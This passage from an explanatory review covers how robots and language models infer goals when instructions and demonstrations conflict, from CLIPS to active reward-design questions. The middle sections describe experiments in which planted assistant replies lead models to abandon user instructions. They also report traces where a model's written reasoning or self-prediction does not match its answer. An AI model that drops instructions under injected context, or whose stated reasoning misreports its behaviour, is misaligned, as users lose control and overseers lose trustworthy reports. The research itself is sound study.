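| People, instruction and actions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
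| Model, actions only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| People, actions only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

The model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.965 when both had the instruction and at 0.925 when neither did. When only the people had it, the correlation was 0.87. The researchers chose the amount of Boltzmann noise to fit these same judgements, which inflates the correlation a little, but it stayed high across many noise settings. The instruction helped most at the start, and by the end the actions alone were nearly as informative.

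### How actions settle what a sentence means

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) makes the observer the person's assistant. Its system, cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), infers the person's goal from what she says and does, then picks the action with the lowest expected cost over the goals that are still plausible.

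CLIPS assumes that the person mentions a random handful of the important steps in her plan. The probability of a sentence is therefore a sum over commands c that could lie behind it:

P(u | π) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | π)

This is how CLIPS handles incomplete instructions. In one problem, the person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem. Someone who plans to use two keys can easily ask for only one, so the request doesn't count against that plan. CLIPS fetches both keys, whereas an assistant that took the request literally would fetch only one.

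Ambiguous instructions work differently. When the person asks for "the red key" and the maze has three red keys, the request fits all of them about equally well. Her movements make some gems more likely to be her goal than others, and the plan for the most likely gem needs one particular key. Her actions therefore change which key the assistant thinks she means, without making her words any less true.

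The CLIPS assistant updates only on the person's actions and words, not on its own behaviour. If it treated its own inaction as part of the joint plan, it would infer that she had chosen a goal that needs no help.

They wrote 30 problems for the maze and 25 for VirtualHome, a simulated household where the person might be setting a table or gathering ingredients. One hundred people each judged 15 of the maze problems.

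| Evidence used | Probability of the true goal, maze | Probability of the true goal, household |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and actions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| People's judgements | 0.67 | not measured |

A perfect score is impossible because some problems leave several goals open. CLIPS's goal judgements correlated with the average person's at 0.93, compared with 0.85 for a typical participant's. In the maze, the alternative methods took 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps to finish. GPT-4V, a vision and language model from 2023, gave the true goal only 0.29, but this result probably has little bearing on current models. The main limits are that the goal lists are short (4 gems, or 6 to 12 household tasks) and that a program played the person when the researchers measured how much the assistant helped.

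### No trial contained a real conflict

Neither study tested a contradiction. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' list of problem types, every maze instruction is either ambiguous or partial. The closest case to a contradiction is a person who asks for a yellow key while walking towards a red one, but she needs both keys, so her words and actions fit the same three gems. Ying and colleagues wrote each instruction as something the person might say during that episode. High agreement with people therefore shows that multiplying the likelihoods of words and actions works when the two complete each other, but it doesn't show what happens when one of them is wrong.

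The formula still gives an answer in that case, and a constructed example shows how. The courier's owner says "take the short cut". She may be planning to take the lawn, the car park or the streets, and the three plans start out equally likely. Only the lawn and the car park are short cuts. Suppose the language model assigns her sentence a probability of 2% under either short cut and 0.01% under the streets. At each corner, she makes the turn that fits her plan 90% of the time. That turn would have a probability of 5% under each of the other two plans.

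| | Lawn | Car park | Streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the sentence | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.2% |
| If she then turns towards the car park | 5.3% | 94.7% | under 0.1% |
| If she instead turns towards the streets | 47.8% | 47.8% | 4.3% |
| After two more turns that fit the streets | 3.2% | 3.2% | 93.6% |

The turn towards the car park settles an ambiguity, but the turns towards the streets overturn the instruction. How soon they do so depends on the 0.01% probability that the language model gave the sentence under the streets. If it had been 0.0001%, the same three turns would leave the streets at only 13%. The language model's probability serves as β_p, the trust in written rewards, but no one has calibrated it for that purpose. It measures how likely the sentence is as a description of the plan, not how often this owner says one thing and wants another.

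Ying and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, which is that the speaker in their model always describes the best plan, while real people forget steps or describe a worse one. They also found that the inference could go wrong when the person stood idle for a few extra steps. An engineer could include a small probability that the sentence is unrelated to the plan, as in the habit calculation, but would have to set that probability from knowledge of the person.

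### Instructions against planted replies

Large language models face a version of this conflict when a prompt contains an instruction and examples that break it. They are good at in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt without further training, and that skill can work against the instruction. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) included a task whose prompt contained an instruction to break a repeating pattern. Every model did poorly, and among the larger ones only GPT-4 and one instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 scored above zero. Newer models still show the effect.

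Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested whether 13 models follow an instruction or a pattern of earlier replies that contradicts it. A user's first message asks for a certain kind of answer to every question in the conversation, such as a translation into Russian. The researchers then insert between 1 and 50 replies, written in the assistant's name, that all do something else, such as translating into French. Finally, the user asks a new question, and the researchers record whether the model follows the instruction or the pattern. They ran 35 sets of questions for each combination of model, instruction and number of replies.

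Five of the instructions asked for a fixed phrase, such as "USA" where the planted replies were "EU". Eight asked for full responses, such as translations, code in a particular language or a casual tone. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over all numbers of planted replies. It also shows the number of planted replies at which the rate first fell to 50% or below.

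| Model | Fixed phrase: average | Falls to 50% at | Full response: average | Falls to 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
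| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

Across all 13 models, the averages were 27% for fixed phrases and 43% for full responses. Every model followed at least some instructions much less often as planted replies accumulated. A model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, did not significantly predict its rate for either kind of instruction. As Camassa and Shiller say, the set-up is artificial, because people don't normally receive 50 wrong answers in a row without commenting.

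### Whether the pattern is good evidence about the user

These results don't necessarily show a machine revising a stated goal in light of demonstrations, because the user didn't produce the examples. The replies are in the assistant's own name, and under the rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adopted, an assistant should learn nothing about the user's goal from its own past actions.

The user's silence could still be evidence. Suppose one person in 1,000 writes "Russian" when she means French, and a person who wants Russian lets a French reply pass without complaint half the time. Each uncorrected French reply then doubles the odds that the user wants French. The odds are still about 500 to 1 for Russian after one reply, but they are about even after 10 and about 1,000 to 1 for French after 20. This assumes that each silence is separate evidence, which would be wrong if a script were sending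 the questions without reading the answers.

So it might be sensible for a model to switch after dozens of replies, but switching after one is much harder to defend. A single reply brought four models down to 50% or below on the fixed phrases.

The effect of output format is also hard to explain as inference about the user. Twenty uncorrected replies are about equally good evidence of what the user wants whether each is one word or a paragraph, but models abandoned the instruction much sooner when the replies were single phrases. Camassa and Shiller ran two further tasks on three models to find out why. In one, the model had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", while every planted reply was "economics". This task requires reading the question but produces one-word answers, and the results resembled those for fixed phrases. In the other, the model had to ignore the question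 and write a few sentences of random facts on a set topic. It resisted the pattern at least as well as in the original full-response tasks. The variety of the output therefore seems to matter more than engagement with the question. Camassa and Shiller suggest that parts of the network that copy earlier text dominate when the answer is a single repeated phrase, which is plausible, though they did not test it directly.

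The content of the instruction mattered too. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to fixed-phrase instructions 87% of the time when the phrase matched its trained values or the facts (e.g. "I love being helpful") and 6% of the time when the phrase went against them. This gap could mean that the model was inferring the user's goal, since few people sincerely want to hear "I hate being helpful" 50 times, or that training had made it reluctant to write the phrase. Averaged over all models, the gap was only 12 percentage points.

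### What the reasoning traces add

Two of the models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this helped a great deal. On fixed phrases, reasoning raised the rate of following the instruction from 17% to 64% for GPT-5.2 and from 2% to 68% for Hermes-4 70B. On full responses, it raised the rates from 57% to 92% and from 4% to 60%. (The 17% comes from the comparison of reasoning settings, where the paper's main results give 10%, but the gain is large either way.)

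Camassa and Shiller print three traces from Hermes in which the final answer followed the pattern. In a conversation with 43 planted French translations, the model used the examples to infer a different goal, writing that the user had probably intended French and that the request for Russian was a mistake.

In a second conversation, the user asked for "I hate being helpful". The model wrote that its programming probably ruled out negative statements, and answered "I love being helpful". It had drawn a conclusion about itself, while its view of what the user wanted stayed the same.

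In the third trace, which concerns "USA" and "EU", the model's reasoning identified the conflict and attributed it to the earlier replies. It correctly concluded that the answer should be "USA", but the model still wrote "EU".

All three conversations get the same score because the experiment records only whether the output matches the pattern. The traces are a few chosen examples from one model, so they can't show how common each case is. The third trace shows that the written reasoning need not be what produces the answer, so the first is weaker evidence of goal inference than it looks.

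Asking a model directly what it will do has similar problems. Camassa and Shiller had models predict, just before the final question, whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. Llama 3.3 predicted 14% of the time that it would follow the instruction, but it followed it 93% of the time. Making a prediction also changed some models' behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction 41% of the time without a prediction and 14% with one, while GPT-5.2 rose from 10% to 33%.

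### One bad example among good ones

A conflict purely between examples shows more of what happens inside a model. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four small models (two Qwen3 and two Llama 3, with up to 8 billion parameters) examples of a hidden rule. The rule was an arithmetic operation in one task and a mapping from invented words to real ones in the other. The researchers then changed one example so that it followed a different rule.

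Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. It still fell when seven correct examples surrounded the bad one. In the arithmetic task, when the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed that example's rule 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B.

If one example in ten is wrong, seven examples of addition and one of multiplication favour addition by at least 500,000 to 1, so the contrary example should hardly affect a Bayesian reader's conclusion. The models' errors are therefore much too frequent to come from careful weighing of the evidence, but these models are small and larger ones may do better.

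Jiao and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect each rule. With one bad example, the probes detected both rules in the early and middle layers. The model only began to favour an answer in the late layers, where both rules gained probability. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, while switching off random heads reduced it. For Qwen3-4B the gain was only about 2%. A model can represent the right rule and still output the wrong one, so the output alone is a poor guide to which rule the model represents internally.

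### One sentence that changes an instruction's effect

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, found that a single sentence could reverse an instruction. They told one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse". They then asked it to complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray ___" and recorded the probability of each word. They tested 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words.

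The instruction alone raised the probability of the swapped word ("letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. The researchers then added a sentence between the instruction and the question, without explaining its purpose.

| Instruction | Sentence in between | Effect on the instructed completion |
|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Almost none |
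| Read "mouse" as "letter" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Reversed |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Reversed |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Weakened, not reversed |

Without an instruction, the same sentences had almost no effect, so the reversal depends on how the sentence relates to the instruction. Of the three experiments, this one is the closest to a contrary action changing how a model interprets a request. The pattern held under four other wordings on a subset of 56 pairs.

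The evidence for reinterpretation is still weak, as Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge. Their results could mean that the model reinterpreted the instruction, or only that it became more likely to produce words it had recently seen in a similar role. Their instruction is about how to read a word, but the test measures which word the model writes, so a model could read "letter" as "mouse" and still write "mouse" without violating the instruction. Because they tested only one model on 30 words, the result is best taken as a demonstration that the effect exists.

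### Telling imitation from a change of goal

All three experiments support the claim that a model's output follows the examples, but none establishes that the model has inferred a different goal. Separating goals from errors is hard when the evidence is a person's behaviour. With a model, the experimenter has an advantage because she controls the whole prompt and can design cases where the explanations predict different answers.

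The courier's two routes give a simple design. The prompt says "choose the quickest route", and every worked example takes the slower route B round the lawn instead of route A across it. The test then offers two new choices:

- On street 1, neither route touches a lawn. Route A takes 2 minutes and route B takes 5.
- On street 2, the labels are the other way round. Route A takes 5 minutes and avoids the lawn, while route B takes 2 minutes and crosses it.

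| What the model is doing | Street 1 | Street 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction literally | A | B |
| Wanting speed but avoiding lawns | A | A |
| Repeating the label "B" | B | B |
| Preferring long trips | B | A |

Each explanation leads to a different pair of answers. Camassa and Shiller's tests can't distinguish repeating the pattern from serving a newly inferred goal, because the final question always has the same form as the planted ones, so either behavior would produce the same reply.

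The experiment should also vary the reason for the examples. If the prompt adds that builders had fenced off the lawn that week, the examples are no longer evidence that the owner wants to avoid the lawn. A model inferring a goal should then go back to the quickest route, while one copying the examples should carry on as before. Camassa and Shiller include a useful control of this kind, a variant that tells the model about the planted replies, but scoring the reply alone can't show what goal the model attributes to the user. The source of the examples also matters, because a route the owner chose herself is evidence about what she wants, whereas the assistant's own earlier mistakes are not.

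Questions about the goal belong in a separate copy of the conversation, since asking a model to predict its behaviour can change that behaviour. The methods of Jiao and colleagues suggest a stronger test for models whose internal activity researchers can access. If a probe can find the inferred goal, changing that part of the network's activity should change the model's choices on both streets to match the new goal. Finding the goal with a probe isn't enough, because the information may be present without affecting the answer.

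Such an experiment also needs a standard for the right answer, and the product of likelihoods gives one only after someone chooses the error rates. A comparison with people, like Ying and colleagues', would help. Researchers could show participants the same conflicting instructions and examples, ask what the speaker wants, and see whether models change their answers after about as many examples as people do.

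## Asking the person to settle the conflict

When the robot can't tell from the evidence whether the stated reward or the demonstration is wrong, it can ask the person. If it can ask only a few questions, it has to choose them carefully, because she would answer many questions the same way whatever she wanted.

### What a question is worth

The usual measure is expected information gain. It builds on entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 0 when the robot is certain and 1 when two candidate rewards are equally likely. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, write the gain from a question q as

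gain(q) = H(c | q) − Σ P(r) × H(c | q, r)

Here c is the person's answer, and the sum runs over the candidate rewards r. H(c | q) is the entropy of the answer when the robot predicts it by averaging over all the candidates. H(c | q, r) is the entropy that would remain if the robot knew that r was the true reward. The Boltzmann formula gives the probability of each answer. The gain is how much the robot expects the entropy of its posterior to fall once the person answers.

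A good question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give without hesitation. Mindermann and colleagues point out that choosing questions only because the robot can't predict the answers would also favour questions that people answer at random.

Suppose the courier robot assigns equal probability to "time only" and "time and lawn", with β = 1. It shows the owner two 5-minute routes that differ only in whether they cross the lawn. If she minds the lawn being crossed, she picks the route that avoids it 99.8% of the time. If she wants only speed, she picks at random. Her predicted answer has an entropy of 0.81 bits, but 0.51 bits of that come from randomness in her choice, so the robot expects to gain only 0.30 bits of information about her goal. If she picks the route across the lawn, the probability of "time and lawn" drops to 0.5%. If she picks the other route, that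 probability rises only to 67%, because an indifferent owner would avoid the lawn half the time.

The robot can remove this noise by accepting "either" as an answer. If she says "either" whenever she has no preference, the question yields the full bit. Without that option, asking her to choose between routes A and B yields 0.72 bits, since one route is clearly better under each candidate. But those routes also differ in length, so her answer has more than one possible explanation.

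### Telling an omission from a mistake

We assume that the three explanations of the owner's walks along route B are equally likely, and that her habit affects only her own walks, not the routes she chooses for the robot. The table shows her most likely answer to each question, its probability, and the expected gain.

| What the robot asks | Minds the lawn | Wants speed, walks from habit | Enjoys long trips | Gain (bits) |
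|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk this street again | B, 95% | B, 100% | B, 95% | 0.02 |
| Route A or route B? | B, 95% | A, 95% | B, 95% | 0.66 |
| Two 5-minute routes, one across the lawn | Avoids lawn, 99.8% | No preference | No preference | 0.24 |
| The same, with "either" allowed | Avoids lawn, 99.8% | "Either" | "Either" | 0.92 |
| Two routes off the lawn, 2 or 5 minutes | 2 minutes, 95% | 2 minutes, 95% | 5 minutes, 95% | 0.66 |

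Another demonstration on the same street would add almost no evidence, because all three explanations predict route B. Asking her to choose between A and B distinguishes the habit from the two real preferences. Asking about the pair that differs only in the lawn then shows which of those preferences she has.

A comparison also shows her the options, whereas an observer of a demonstration has to guess which options she considered. The shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts could have picked them if someone had held up both packs. If the courier's owner wrongly believes that a fence surrounds the lawn, the robot can show her that route A is open. If she then prefers route A for the robot, her detour came from a mistaken belief and the stated goal doesn't need to change.

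The robot can also ask whether the street she wrote the reward for had a lawn, since inverse reward design requires that information anyway.

### A confident robot sees no reason to ask

The robot computes the gain from its own beliefs, so a wrongly confident robot undervalues questions. In the earlier case, the owner wrote "time only" for the street with the lawn, the robot trusts her written rewards more than her demonstrations (β_p = 3, β_d = 1), and she has walked route B once. The robot's odds are about 400 to 1 for "time only". Asking her to choose between A and B has an expected gain of only 0.01 bits, compared with 0.72 bits at even odds. If the robot asked anyway and she chose B twice, the odds would be even.

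The robot is therefore least likely to ask when it has dismissed a contradiction too quickly. One remedy is to choose questions using a distribution over goals that is wider than the product of the likelihoods, such as those Krasheninnikov and colleagues construct.

### Asking the designer to choose among rewards

Mindermann and colleagues ask the designer about rewards instead of routes. In their method, active inverse reward design, she chooses from a series of small sets of rewards rather than searching for one good reward. Each time, she picks the reward whose behaviour in the training environment she likes best, and the robot updates its posterior with the inverse reward design likelihood.

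Ordinary inverse reward design learns only which behaviour the designer considers best in the environment where she tuned the reward. In the paper's example, a traveller tunes a flight-booking reward until it picks a $7 nonstop flight. She would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgets to include this because the assistant never wrongly picks one during tuning. Later it books a cheap overnight flight. Asking her to choose between two rewards, one that picks a $6 overnight flight and one that picks an $8 daytime flight, could have prevented this. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice would show whether avoiding an overnight flight is worth $2 to her.

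Several questions with small menus can also reveal more than one question with a large menu. A perfectly rational designer who picks one reward from a list of five gives one of five possible answers, but if she compares the rewards in pairs, she can reveal her full ranking, which is one of 120. A small menu also makes the normalising constant easy to compute, because the sum covers only the rewards on the menu.

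The paper compares discrete queries with feature queries. A discrete query asks the designer to choose from a short list of complete rewards. A feature query fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to set one, two or three others, perhaps with sliders that show how the behaviour changes. The robot builds both kinds greedily, adding at each step the reward or feature that most increases the expected information gain.

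The two test domains were a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each and a ten-by-ten grid with 20 objects that the robot should approach or avoid. The robot asked 20 questions in one training environment. It then planned with the average of its posterior in 100 new environments, where the researchers measured regret.

- With randomly chosen menus, small ones led to lower regret than full inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Larger menus did better on the first question.
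- Greedily chosen menus of five rewards clearly beat random menus, and did as well as the best of 10,000 random candidates.
- Feature queries worked well even with one adjustable weight. Choosing the fixed weights carefully helped too, but choosing only which feature to ask about gave most of the benefit.
- Larger menus lowered the total regret over the 20 questions, but the simulation unrealistically assumed that people answer long menus as accurately as short ones.

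The questions could also use simpler rewards than the one the robot was trying to learn. When the true reward included hundreds of interactions between features, the robot could still learn it from questions about linear rewards, as long as its candidate rewards included interactions. When the robot wrongly assumed a linear reward, its posterior became very concentrated but its regret stayed high.

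A program played the designer in every test, answering with the same Boltzmann formula and β of 0.5 that the robot used for inference. The results therefore show how well the questions work when the robot's model of the person is exactly right. Mindermann and colleagues leave tests with real designers to later work.

Like ordinary inverse reward design, the method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. To learn about lawns, the robot has to ask about a street with a lawn.

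### Choosing the type of feedback

A demonstration is also an answer to a question, so the robot can compare the expected information gain from requesting one with the gain from offering a menu or a pair of routes. Jeon and colleagues propose calculating this gain for every available type of feedback, each with its own choice set, and asking for the type with the highest gain. They note that an engineer could include a penalty for the person's time in the calculation.

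They tested the idea with demonstrations and comparisons in eight 25×25 grid worlds, four for training and four for testing. The reward depended on the colour of each square. The robot could ask about ten pairs of start and goal positions in each world. It asked for ten pieces of feedback in a row, and they averaged the results over 50 true rewards.

Demonstrations were most useful at first, when the robot knew little, but their benefit soon levelled off. Comparisons took longer but were more precise in the end. A robot that could use both had lower regret than one that used only demonstrations, and it needed fewer steps than one that used only comparisons.

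The experiment simplifies the proposal. The simulated people never made mistakes, and the robot treated each answer as a hard constraint. The robot picked the question that would leave the fewest candidates instead of computing information gain. It judged demonstrations by their average outcome but comparisons by their worst case, which favours demonstrations.

The recommended order still makes sense for the courier, for another reason. A demonstration is a good way to discover that the owner avoids the lawn. Once that demonstration conflicts with the stated reward, a comparison is the better follow-up, because a second demonstration may repeat the first one's mistake.

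### Noticing what the demonstrations neglected

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues let the robot work out which part of the goal to ask about. They give each feature its own rationality coefficient, so that a person can be careful about some features and careless about others:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × wᵢ × φᵢ(ξ))

Because βᵢ and wᵢ appear only as a product, the person behaves the same way whether she doesn't care about a feature (wᵢ = 0) or didn't attend to it (βᵢ = 0), so the two cases can't be distinguished from any number of such demonstrations.

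The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It compares each feature's variance with the variance simulated demonstrators produce when they do and don't optimise that feature, and picks the most probable set of neglected features. After a language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, the robot names what it is unsure about, such as the distance to a laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When learning from the new demonstrations, it assigns a high β to the named feature and a low β to the others. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

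Merker and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The task had four relevant features, and some tests added four irrelevant ones. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, then up to five targeted ones. The method generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features did, and performed nearly as well as a version that was told which features were missing. When two features were neglected, the size of the advantage depended on which two.

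They then recruited 12 people to guide a real arm by hand. Each person taught it under three conditions, in which the robot asked for a demonstration without explanation, first showed the motion it had learned, or named the feature it was unsure about. Participants gave 216 demonstrations in total.

| How the robot asked | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.018 |
| Showed its learned motion | −0.016 |
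| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature did better than the other two conditions by a statistically significant margin, but most of the benefit came from the adjusted β values. Without them, the demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the reward by −0.017. When all three conditions used the same adjustment, the differences were no longer significant. So the explanation helped mainly by giving the robot good reason to assume that people were attending to the named feature.

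Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the participants' workload. Five people preferred it, five preferred seeing the robot's motion, and two preferred no guidance. The wording also caused confusion. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people showed it a comfortable working distance and others moved as far away as they could.

The study provides limited evidence about contradictions because the experimenters told participants that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. Nobody had the chance to say that they didn't care about a feature, so the study did not test whether a question can separate indifference from inattention. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations.

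The variance test would also miss a consistent habit. If the courier's owner takes route B ten times, the lawn feature never varies, so the robot would conclude that she was paying attention to it and would not ask about it, even though her walks contradict the stated goal of "time only".

### Asking for comparisons instead of more demonstrations

A person who struggled to demonstrate a feature may struggle again. After the diagnosis, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) therefore has the robot ask the person to compare pairs of trajectories. The robot keeps what the demonstrations taught it about well-supervised features, resets its beliefs about neglected ones to a flat prior, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses the pairs by expected information gain and tells the person which features to focus on.

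In simulations with a robot arm, this starting point beat ordinary active preference learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The ordinary method has to use its early questions to undo what it wrongly learned from the demonstrations. In a study with human participants, the new starting point and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together.

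Flattening the prior suits a conflict in which nobody knows which source to distrust. The courier would discard what both the walk and the words "time only" suggested about the lawn, keep its belief that time matters, and ask. Discarding that evidence would keep it from being too confident to ask. But if the diagnosis is wrong, the courier also loses good evidence.

Telling the person which features to focus on can mislead the robot, because it then assumes that she ignores all the others. Suppose it asks the owner to think only about the lawn, then shows her routes A and B. She wants speed, so she picks A, which crosses the lawn but is shorter. The robot's formula leaves out time, so it would conclude that she likes the robot to cross lawns. Showing her two routes of equal length avoids this error, whether or not she follows the instruction.

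### Choosing where to ask

The choice of environment can matter as much as the choice of question. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, from July 2026, proves that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous when another environment allows trajectories that differ in ways the first one doesn't. For example, feedback from a street without a lawn can't show whether the person objects to crossing lawns.

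The paper's method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), first lists every constraint on the reward that feedback in the training environments could provide. It then greedily selects environments that together supply all these constraints, and finally selects the feedback within them. The feedback can be demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops.

The best type of feedback depends on how much the person can give. In one small grid world, with 1 to 20 pieces of feedback of each type, demonstrations always left the fewest possible rewards because each one rules out many alternatives. Comparisons did almost as well with 15 or more pieces. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow the possibilities the most, since they can also rank two imperfect trajectories. These results agree with Jeon and colleagues' finding that demonstrations should come first.

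The main experiments used two kinds of grid world, one of them with lava. Each had 50 layouts that shared a true reward, with 10 layouts held back for testing. The researchers repeated everything with 10 random seeds and compared HSCOT with sampling feedback evenly across environments on the same budget. In the plain grids, HSCOT had zero regret on the held-out layouts with every type of feedback. In the lava grids, its regret was close to zero, though maps in the paper's appendix show an average regret of 0.188 across all the layouts when the feedback was emergency stops. Sampling evenly left more regret than HSCOT did.

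HSCOT also used fewer environments than even sampling. With demonstrations, it needed 4.3 on average in the plain grids and 5.5 in the lava grids, compared with 5.2 and 7.1. Emergency stops in the lava grids required the most environments, at 12.0 and 15.0 respectively.

With even sampling in the lava grids, emergency stops worked better than comparisons. The stops usually happened just before the robot entered lava, whereas two random trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched it. Comparing two random courier routes would have the same problem if neither went near the lawn.

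The experiments involved no people. The method assumes an expert teacher who knows the true reward and never makes a mistake, so it shows how to communicate a goal efficiently, not how to discover one. A robot could borrow the idea of choosing environments, because it can work out which feature differences a street allows without knowing what its owner wants. But one wrong answer would permanently eliminate the true reward, as with the other hard-constraint methods.

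### What questions cannot settle

The person's answer is also evidence that the robot has to interpret, so it still needs a model of how she answers. Mindermann and colleagues warn that setting β too low makes the robot learn too little from her answers, and setting it too high makes it read too much into them. Here too, asking again doesn't correct systematic errors, such as when the owner says she wants to protect the lawn only because it sounds considerate.

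Questions also take time, and information gain doesn't measure whether an answer is worth that time. If the robot is unsure whether the lawn penalty is 60 or 100, asking could remove a full bit of uncertainty without changing its route on any ordinary street.

It is better to compare the burden of asking with the reward the answer would add. At even odds between "time only" and "time and lawn", routes A and B both have an expected reward of −5. If the owner answers the choice between them with β = 1 and the robot follows her answer, the expected reward rises to about −3.6. That gain of about 1.4 points per delivery makes the question worthwhile on the first trip if answering takes her less than 1.4 minutes. The question adds nothing for a single delivery on a street with no lawn.

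The hardest limit is that a robot can't ask about something it doesn't represent. If the owner walks by the river for the dogs' sake, a robot that represents only time and lawns will offer her routes that differ only in those two things. Her answers may make it certain about both without teaching it anything about the river, much as the robot that wrongly assumed a linear reward became confident and still performed badly.

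When the robot has low confidence in every candidate, it has reason to ask an open question instead, such as why she went that way. Bobu and colleagues' estimate of β can detect this low confidence. If she answers "for the river", the engineer or a language model still has to turn that into a feature the robot can measure before the robot can compare routes that differ only in the river.
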